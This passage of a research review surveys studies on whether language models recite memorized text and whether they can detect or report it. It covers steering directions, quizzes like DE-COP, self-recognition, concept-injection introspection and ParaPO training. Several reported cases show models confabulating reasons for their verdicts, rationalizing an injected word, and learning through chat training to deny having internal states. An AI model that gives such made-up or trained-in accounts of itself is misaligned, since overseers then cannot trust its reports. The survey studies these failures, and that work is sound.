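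The large gains are all on MMLU-Pro, and no gain on PopQA or GSM8K exceeds 4.1 points. Hong and colleagues also took 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and that lay on the "wrong" side of the boundary. Steering them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Because all the original answers were wrong, almost any disturbance would have raised accuracy somewhat, and random guessing among MMLU-Pro's usual ten options would be right about 10% of the time. The direction does seem to influence how well the models answer, but it is harder to judge how much more influence it has than another direction of similar strength.

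The result most relevant to memorized text comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which has the same kinds of problems with different numbers. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push even improved accuracy on GSM8K. They infer that the GSM8K problems were in the training data and that the models were partly answering from memory. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the models were reproducing the published solutions.

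Hong and colleagues define memorization as failing to generalize from familiar questions to altered ones, rather than as reproducing text, and they leave open how this relates to other definitions. Most of their memory questions are about facts that appear in many documents. A model that answers "The capital is Washington, D.C." has recalled a fact, but it may not have copied the sentence from any document.

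### Word choice in the questions

Math problems and factual questions also use different words, so a direction that separates them might reflect vocabulary. Hong and colleagues argue that it does not, because one direction works across subjects, formats and languages. Nabi (2026) tested the possibility in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, using a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 math problems and 200 factual questions.

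In an early version of the comparison, a classifier that used only the number of tokens in each question separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99. Nabi therefore chose new questions so that the two groups had similar lengths, which reduced that classifier's AUC to 0.66. On the new questions, a single direction in the activations separated the groups with an AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%, the same scores as a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions.

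But a classifier that received only the words of the questions, weighted by how distinctive they were, reached 0.99, so wording alone can explain nearly all of the separation. The direction already had an AUC of about 0.99 in the first layer, where the model has done little more than convert the question's words into numbers. Nabi concludes that the direction separates these two groups of questions and may not represent reasoning as such.

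The word-counting result makes the separation itself weak evidence of two modes of thinking. It doesn't refute the steering experiments, since a direction can reflect vocabulary and still affect performance. A better test would use questions with nearly the same wording, only some of which the model could answer from memory, much as GSM-Symbolic does.

Nabi also avoids the word "memorization" and calls the second group "factual recall", because a model might answer a factual question by retrieval, general knowledge or reasoning. The label describes the question rather than how the model answers it.

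### The same distinction in a different direction

A useful direction may stop being useful when developers update the model. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a published version that had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on GSM8K problems. Nabi computed the direction separately for each version and took the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

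The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The directions were nearly the same in the first layers, but the cosine fell to 0.17 around the middle. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the new direction was still related to the old one. The best AUC remained 1.00.

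The model therefore still distinguished the two kinds of question, but along a different direction. Nabi got the second AUC of 1.00 by fitting a new direction to the retrained model, so it doesn't show how well the old one would have worked. Nabi also didn't do the training, and other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the shift. Still, anyone who reuses a detector after a model update should check it again. This matters for methods such as the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which keeps such a direction fixed throughout reinforcement learning and uses it to steer the model toward reasoning.

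### Familiar problems and new sentences

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B by reinforcement learning on a set of math problems that included 64 from a well-known benchmark, and held back 64 others. The reward depended only on the final answer and, to a small extent, the format, so the model practiced the problems without studying their written solutions.

Before training, the model solved 14.1% of the problems it would practice and 13.2% of the others. Afterwards it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. The difference suggests that practice affected the model's performance, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The model showed no sign of having learned the published solutions. They became less predictable to it by the same amount in both groups, and a detector based on loss stayed at an AUC of 0.49. When Dai and colleagues trained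 the model on the solutions, the same detector reached 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two.

Familiarity, factual recall and recitation can separate in ordinary requests as well. The table shows what one would expect in four invented cases.

| Request | Familiar text or subject? | Calls for a fact? | Recitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the Gettysburg Address | Yes | No, for a whole text | Yes |
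| State in one sentence who gave it and when | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Summarize a pasted article that was in the training data | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational | Yes | No | Possibly, from a textbook |

Hong and colleagues measure their direction at the end of the question, before the answer begins, so it can't show how the model will produce its sentences. This is a particular problem for proofs. A request for a proof should look like a request for reasoning at that point, but the model might then reproduce a textbook's proof word for word.

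An experimenter could test whether a detector responds to recitation itself by holding familiarity constant. The model would continue some memorized passages word for word and retell others in new words, and a search of the training data would confirm which outputs were copies. A detector of familiarity should give high readings in both conditions. A model that relied on such a signal when asked whether it was reciting would wrongly say yes about the retold passages.

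## What models answer when asked about memorized text

Probes and probability scores use numbers that a chatbot's users never see. Asking the model and scoring its answers is simpler, and also works with commercial models whose activations are secret. But few such tests cover recitation. In most, the model has to recognize a passage supplied in the prompt, judge what it can do, or say who wrote a text.

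### Picking the original out of four

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave models a multiple-choice quiz on books. For each question, the model had to pick the real passage from among three paraphrases of it by Anthropic's Claude 2. Models tend to favor certain positions, such as answer A, so the quiz repeated each question with the answers in all 24 possible orders. A book's score was the share of correct answers over all its passages and orders. *DE-COP* compared the scores of older books, mostly bestsellers, with those of books published after the models' training.

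In five models, the scores separated the older books from the newer ones with an average AUC of 0.92. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the real passage from older books 72% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They did much worse at producing the text. When Duarte and colleagues masked names in the passages, the two models filled in the correct name 31% and 39% of the time. Given the first 32 tokens, they continued the passage closely in only 1% and 8% of cases. So a model may recognize many passages it would almost never recite.

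Some of the success could come from the paraphrases. Claude 2.1 had an AUC of 0.95 when Claude 2 wrote them and 0.88 when ChatGPT did, which suggests that it partly recognized the wording of its own model family. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the quiz data also contained error messages and half-finished sentences, and that paraphrases ranged from 20% to 250% of the original's length. Still, ten people who answered part of the quiz averaged only 34%, and they did better on the newer books, whereas the models did better on the older ones.

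Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used the same quiz on programming books from O'Reilly Media. For text behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o's scores separated older books from newer ones with an AUC of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the test had only 24 books. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ends in the same month, had an AUC of 0.56. Rosenblat and colleagues take this as evidence that changes in language over time don't explain GPT-4o's result, though the smaller model may be less able to detect such changes.

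These scores are for whole books, and each combines small advantages from hundreds or thousands of answers. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) scored 600 passages one by one, using a prompt that asked outright which passage was "verbatim from your training data". The scores were only 58 to 63 out of 100. Someone who asks a chatbot about a paragraph it has just written also has only one passage to go on, which is harder than judging a whole book.

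### Six models near chance

Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared four tests on the same texts:

- **Original among paraphrases.** The model picks the real passage out of four, as in DE-COP.
- **Masked name.** The model fills in a name that the researchers have removed from the passage.
- **Ranking.** The model gets the title of a paper or article and orders three passages by how likely they are to appear in it. One is real, one is a paraphrase and one comes from somewhere else.
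- **Continuation.** The model gets the title and the opening of the passage and writes the rest.

The researchers used about 100 passages from late-2020 scientific papers, which they assumed were in the training data, and about 100 from papers dated November 2024 to April 2025, which were too recent to be in it. They also used passages from the 2020 and 2025 versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles. The six models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

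No test worked. Across models and collections, the AUC was 0.42 to 0.55 for picking the original, 0.47 to 0.57 for ranking, 0.48 to 0.56 for masked names and 0.50 to 0.52 for continuation. Because each passage gets a simple right or wrong, the AUC follows from two rates:

AUC = (1 + success rate on old texts − success rate on new texts) / 2

The rates themselves show what went wrong. These are the results for picking the original passage from a scientific paper (Llama gave too many unusable answers to include):

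| Model | Correct, old papers | Correct, new papers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 20% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 25% | 41% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 82% | 0.55 |

Claude can't have remembered papers that appeared after its training, yet it picked the real passage 82% of the time. It must have inferred which version read like the original. A correct pick from an old paper could come from the same inference, so it is weak evidence of memory. In the ranking test, the models instead rated passages from 0 to 10. They usually gave both the original and the paraphrase 8 to 10 and the unrelated passage 0 to 3, which they could do without remembering the text, just by having a sense of what the paper is about.

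The failure doesn't prove that the models remembered nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those papers were in the training data. The Wikipedia comparison is even weaker, since a 2025 version may share much of its wording with the 2020 one. Janicki and colleagues chose passages from the most distinctive parts of the papers, whereas bestsellers appear in many copies and excerpts online. The result is therefore compatible with DE-COP's success on books.

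The best sign of memory came from masking every name in a passage. Claude recovered 46% of the names in old papers and 36% in new ones, and the other five models also did better on the old papers. But newer names are harder to guess, which could also explain the difference.

All six models date from 2023 or 2024. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes another quiz that turns a text into several multiple-choice questions, but no published test of this kind seems to cover models released in 2026. Better reasoning could make such tests less informative, since the two models that did best on old papers also did best on papers they had not been trained on.

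### Confident about a problem, doubtful about its variant

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, looked for an indirect effect of memorization, on what models believe they can do. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as follows:

1. Ask the model for a problem in science, technology, engineering or medicine that is difficult but that it can just solve. Ask again, in a separate prompt, whether the problem is feasible.
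2. Make three altered versions. Another model swaps the technical terms for related ones, a translation program puts the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a simple rule changes the numbers by about 15% and reorders lists.
3. Give the altered versions to the first model, which must either solve each one or declare it infeasible.

Each model produced 34 problems per subject, and so faced 102 altered versions in each. The table gives the percentage that it called infeasible.

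| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 82 | 66 | 84 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83 | 88 | 64 | 79 | 79 |
| Mistral Large | 96 | 42 | 55 | 40 | 58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 31 | 37 | 42 | 46 |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorized solutions, which no longer helped once the details changed. They also report how often a model's answers conflicted across pairs of versions, but those figures contain an error. Claude's overall score of 0.32 is lower than its score in all four subjects, which is impossible for an average.

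The reversals are large, but memorization is only one possible cause. The prompt asked for problems at the edge of the model's ability, where a small increase in difficulty should change the answer. The altered versions may well have been harder, with instructions in one language and data in another. Changing every number by 15% can also make consistent figures inconsistent, and if an altered problem no longer made sense, "infeasible" was the right answer. Kale and Nadadur checked only a tenth of the samples by hand.

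The study also didn't test whether the original problems, which the models had made up on request, resembled anything in the training data. A useful control would be to alter problems that the models can't have memorized. If they reversed themselves just as often on those, memory wouldn't explain the reversals. The study shows that these models' judgments of their own ability are unstable, which is a reason to doubt their other self-reports, but it doesn't show that they mistake recall for reasoning.

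### Recognizing one's own writing

Self-recognition research tests whether a model can tell its own text from text by people or other models. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), Ackerman and Panickssery reported that Llama 3 8B Instruct could distinguish its writing from that of comparable models when it had both texts side by side. It did less well when the texts were the same length.

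Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could not reliably recognize their own writing. Each model judged whether it had written each of 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500. It had written a tenth of each set, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than chance. On the long texts, 98% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of those texts.

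GPT-5 almost never claimed to have written a text. In one case it reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". A denial made out of caution doesn't show whether the model had any sign that the text was its own. Similarly, if a chatbot had learned to deny copying, its denials wouldn't show whether it had any sign that it was copying.

St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how the studies were designed. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and found that models recognized their own writing more accurately when shown two texts side by side than when shown one alone. They also confirmed that models tend to pick the text they rate higher as their own. Strong models therefore look good at self-recognition when the other text comes from a weak model. The researchers used public quality ratings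 to estimate accuracy against an equally good writer. The average was 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 72% and 62%, so some models seem to have a modest ability to recognize their own writing.

That ability appears to concern style. St. Amand and colleagues trained one model to claim another model's writing as its own, and it still did so when asked in other ways. Models' descriptions of themselves may not be specific to them either, since *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that these descriptions fit other models about as well.

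A model can appear to recognize recitation when it is only judging style. After reciting the Gettysburg Address, it might say the text was memorized because it sounds like Lincoln, and say it composed the bridge speech because the phrasing is typical of a chatbot. Both answers would seem correct. But the same method would give the wrong answer for a recited encyclopedia paragraph in the model's usual plain prose, and for a newly composed parody of Lincoln.

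Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, tested whether models could identify which part of a text had been changed, instead of judging the text as a whole. One model wrote a story, another changed a portion of it, and the first had to say which portion. Across 36,000 stories, six leading models did better than chance, but less well on longer stories and worst on changes near the beginning or end. The task resembles marking recited passages in an answer, except that another model wrote the altered portion, whereas a model produces recited sentences itself.

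### Who supplied the words

A simpler task is to identify which words in a conversation came from the user and which from the model. The six models Ranjan and colleagues tested scored low on this after a delay, and they had a strong bias toward crediting the user. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. When they were told after each answer whether it was right, both figures became 57%. The average was about 57% in either case, so feedback shifted the bias without improving the models' ability to tell the sources apart. After controlling for other factors, the models' stated confidence didn't predict whether an answer was correct.

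*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) came closer to asking a model about text it had just written. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B answer a request and then say whether they had written the opening of its answer, a technique called prefilling. One request was to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the prefilled opening was "Haggis is". The model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% for short openings in five subjects.

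To find out what the verdict depended on, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the activations stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The answer stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The reverse change made the model label openings it had written freely as prefilled, for all eight topics they tried. The model was apparently comparing the answer with what it was going to write about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which also reports injecting concepts into activations, suggests that self-recognition may work this way.

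The explanations were less reliable than the verdicts. In one transcript, the model correctly reported that its opening had been prefilled, but gave as its reason that a phrase was "slightly more elaborate than my typical language". If the model reached its verdict by comparing the opening with its plan, as the replacement experiments suggest, this explanation was a confabulation.

The prefill test can't detect recitation either. A model that recites the Address as planned has written what it intended, just as it has with the bridge speech, so "not prefilled" is the right answer to both. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models predict more confidently when reading their own output than when reading other models' output. They point out that memorized text produces confident predictions too, and ask, but don't answer, how a model tells memorized text from its own output.

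### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have asked models which parts of a text they had just freely written were recited, and then checked their answers by searching the training data. So nobody knows how often a chatbot is right when it says it did or didn't copy a passage.

Researchers could already ask a chat model whether its answers are copied and verify what it says, since OLMoTrace can check those answers against the model's full training data. Barmina et al. and Aerni et al. both measured copying in freely written text, but neither group asked the models about it.

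Long recitations are rare after ordinary prompts, so an experimenter would have to collect many answers. If one answer in a hundred contained a long recitation, a model that always labeled its answers as composed would be right 99% of the time. The experimenter would therefore have to count missed recitations separately from composed answers labeled as recited.

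## Whether models can report their own internal states

A probe can detect a sign of recitation in a model's activations, but the model can report that sign only if training has taught it to use the sign in later steps of its computation to produce an answer. A model could also infer the answer from the text alone, so some researchers change its activations, keep the text the same, and check whether its reports change.

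### Which activations can reach words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found evidence that a model can report only a small part of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would shift h_final,t′, and it is averaged over 1,000 prompts. J_ℓ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

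They then took Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts such as "rugby" and split each one into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, they could change its answer by swapping one sport's representation for another's. Swapping the first part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The method picks out directions that affect word choice, so some gap was to be expected.

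In another experiment, which bears more directly on recitation, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it either to continue the text or to say how long a line was. The model used the line length in both tasks, since it broke its new lines at about the right place. But numbers appeared in the lens readings only when the question required a count. In one example, changing the readings from the forties to the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65 but didn't move the line break. Similarly, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model misname a passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar.

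Continuing the Gettysburg Address is the same kind of task as continuing a Spanish passage, so any signal that accompanies recitation might stay in the part of the activations that the model can't report. The line-length result offers some hope, because the right question brought information that the model had otherwise used without reporting into a form it could report. A question about recitation might do the same, if the model has such a signal.

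### Noticing an injected concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested such reports directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Record the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The result is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
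3. On some trials, add the bread direction at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. With 50 concepts and the best choice of layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect one.

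To test whether an injection just makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But explaining the setup to the model mattered a great deal. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection. A user who asks a chatbot whether it copied something doesn't give it such an explanation either.

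### Disowning a word

In a different experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then injected the bread direction into the activations at tokens before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having used the word. The visible conversation was identical in both cases, so the text can't explain the change. Injecting the concept only during the follow-up question had no similar effect, so having bread in the activations when the model answered that question was not enough. The model seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to output, as Llama 3.1 70B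 did in the previous section's prefilling experiments.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a question about authorship, because the model has to report where a word in its own response came from, and its report depends on activations from before the word appeared. A model asked "Did you just recite that?" would need to use its earlier activations in much the same way. But both recited and composed words can match what the model planned to write, so it would also need some trace of how it arrived at the plan.

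### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues studied how a model detects an injection. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation with many simpler features. One group of features, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates very many other features in earlier layers, each of which weakly suppresses the gates. If the gates' activity falls far enough, the model answers "yes".

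Resetting the main gates to the values they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with "Yes", the same reset cut the rate at which it named the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely different parts of the model.

The base model, before any chat training, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Chat training can also hide this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that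 models learn to deny having thoughts and internal states.

Denials of copying might work the same way, with a trained "no" that only strong evidence can override. Macar and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles asking a model about an earlier answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only during the first turn of a conversation, so the model had to rely on stored activations when it answered later. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported the injection 0.3% of the time by default, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in such models.

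### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected an injected concept in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable answers but named it correctly in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B detected one in 4.3% to 31.7% and named it correctly in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one.

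"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more guesses with related meanings.

In another test, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept's name into the conversation by replacing the model's earlier "Ok" with, for example, "Bread". The word alone produced no false alarms, and it helped the models identify the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%.

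Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, in 29% of answers it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it said it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen answered yes to the original question more often than this at these settings, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains.

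A vague sense that something is unusual would be of little use for reporting recitation, since the model would have to identify recall in particular. The model might not have even that vague sense. An injected concept disturbs its normal processing, whereas reciting a famous speech is normal processing that runs with high confidence, so a mechanism that responds to disturbances may not detect it.

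### Learning labels from one's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used a design that doesn't require any disturbance. It resembles biofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own heart rate or brain activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe and reproduce it:

1. Choose a direction w in the model's activations. In one version, a probe learns it from short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her", with labels for whether the action is wrong.
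2. Run new sentences through the model and compute score = h · w for each, where h is the list of activations.
3. Sort the scores into a high group and a low group, and give each sentence its group's label.
4. Put a list of sentences and labels in the prompt, followed by a new sentence, and ask the model for the new label.

The model's weights don't change, so it has to learn the labels from the examples. Ji-An and colleagues found that models did this well above chance and concluded that models can monitor some of their own activations.

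An experimenter could apply the design to recitation by using Slonski's recitation direction, or by training a probe to distinguish outputs that a search found in the training data from outputs it didn't. The model would continue several hundred openings, only some of which lead into memorized passages. The direction or probe would score each token the model wrote, and the experimenter would label each continuation A or B by its average score. After seeing a list of these labeled examples, the model would continue a new opening and then label its continuation. Neutral letters would keep the model from relying on what it had learned to say about copying, but it could still choose labels by style if, for example, most of the A passages were grand old speeches and most of the B passages were ordinary prose.

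### The input-only explanation

Singh and colleagues are mainly concerned with that shortcut. In the morality version, the model could learn that the labels roughly mean "wrong" and "not wrong" and then judge each action as usual, without monitoring its internal states. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still gave every sentence a definite score, but the scores were unrelated to morality. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

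In another version, the direction came from the main patterns of variation in the activations instead of from moral labels. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the embeddings of a sentence's words, the lists of numbers that the model starts from before any word has affected another. These classifiers did about as well as the language models or better, so an observer with only the text could have matched the models' performance.

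Singh and colleagues state the requirement in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a text t, activations h(t) and a label y, a fair test needs

I(t; y) low and I(h(t); y) high

The label should be hard to predict from the text but easy to predict from the activations.

The shuffled labels meet the first condition, but a model's failure on them is weak evidence that it can't monitor anything. The model may not use an arbitrary direction in its processing, and work by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that most of a model's activations aren't reportable. This makes it hard to choose directions to test, because meaningful ones tend to be predictable from the text and meaningless ones may not be reportable.

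Recitation could be a better test case than morality, because whether a model has memorized a paragraph depends on its training and not just on what the text describes. Two paragraphs from similar manuals can have the same style and subject even though the model memorized only one of them. If an experimenter matched passages in this way and confirmed that a text-only classifier couldn't pick out the memorized ones, a model's success at doing so would be much harder to attribute to cues in the text.

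### Tampered activations or odd text?

Singh and colleagues also challenge the injection experiments. They added trials that left the activations alone but put lines such as "You are obsessed with" some concept in the prompt. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often called these prompts injected thoughts. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama was near chance and favored "injected thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting any kind of irregularity.

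This result is harder to interpret because the best setting for Llama was an injection at layer 2 of 80. A change that early is close to changing the words themselves, so it isn't surprising that the model failed to distinguish the two. However, the search included layers throughout the model, and none of the later ones worked better. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts probably produce much the same activations as an injection, in which case no mechanism inside the model could distinguish them.

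Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to address several of these objections. The prompt lists ten labeled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, without changing the text, and the model must give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own answer as a clue. A general tendency to say yes wouldn't help it choose among ten positions. The table shows averages over six ways of labeling the tokens.

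| Model | Correct position, after an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues had kept only the concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so these figures are higher than they would be for concepts in general. The reports also depended on the labels. When the labels were the digits in shuffled order, Llama claimed an injection in about 87% of the trials that had none.

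When the researchers put the concept's word into the text instead of injecting the concept into the activations, the models rarely identified the word's position. Altering the text therefore had a different effect from altering the activations, which partly answers Singh and colleagues. But the models never had to choose between altered text and altered activations as the explanation.

Zou and colleagues also found two small groups of attention heads behind the answers. One mostly affects whether the model reports an injection, and the other mostly affects which position it names. When they supplied the two groups with activations from injections at different positions, the model named the second group's position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in only 3% to 5%. They argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal and causes the report,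 provided that the report isn't just a direct translation of the injected state into words, but Singh and colleagues consider these conditions insufficient.

### What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about both the evidence for introspection in models and what the word means. Binder and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that it couldn't derive from its training data. They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a challenge from Song and colleagues, who argue that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey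 prefers to call the ability to predict one's own behavior "self-modeling", because it concerns how a model would behave and not the state it is in.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) require a model's report to be accurate and causally linked to the internal state or mechanism it describes. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a poem because the account can imitate what human writers say about their work without any link to the process that produced the poem. They accept a case in which a model correctly judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low, because the temperature affects the text and the text leads to the report.

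Song and colleagues (2025) reject the temperature case because anyone else who read the text could make the same inference. For them, privileged access requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey likewise excludes reports that a model could infer from its own output, and also requires the model to represent its state as a state before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

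Singh and colleagues set the strictest standard for introspection. They accept that the original injection test meets the privileged access condition, since the text contains no sign of the injection. But a model uses its activations for every task, and nobody says that a model introspects when it judges whether a film review is positive. On their view, introspection requires a separate process that monitors the first one and can fail independently of it. Behavior alone can't show that such a process exists, so researchers would have to find it inside the model.

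These definitions differ on whether a chatbot is introspecting when it recites the Gettysburg Address and then correctly says that it was reciting. If it says so because the speech is famous, Comsa and Shanahan's definition seems to count this as introspection, for the same reason as the temperature report. Song and colleagues would reject it, because an outsider could say the same. A memorized paragraph from an obscure manual would be a stronger test, since an outsider would have little evidence that it was memorized. If the model could still report the recitation more reliably than the outsider, it would have the privileged access that Song and colleagues require, though Singh and colleagues would still ask what process had produced the report.

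## Training a model to report or control recitation

Further training can change how much a model recites, and it might also get the model to report when it is reciting. Researchers have made more progress with controlling recitation, which is easier to score because they only have to count copied text.

### Preferring the paraphrase

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage to the passage itself:

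1. Take a million documents from a public collection of web text. Give the model the first 64 tokens of each and let it write the next 32. Keep the 16,000 passages that it continues most faithfully.
2. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrite each passage in different words with the same meaning.
3. Train the first model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method for making one text more probable relative to another.

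For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the paraphrase becomes twice as probable and the original a hundred times less probable, then the loss falls to about 0.46, mostly because of the original's drop. Training can therefore lower the loss just by making memorized text less likely.

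To see whether memorization mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen passages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Passages used in training | Web recitation | Book recitation | Creative writing | Famous quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Random | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Memorized | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

The web and book columns give the percentage of test passages for which more than half of the model's continuation matched the original text in the same order. The creative writing figure is the percentage of 11-grams (short runs of text) that also appear in the Pile. In the last column, the model had to give the opening of a public-domain book or poem from its title, so a high score is good.

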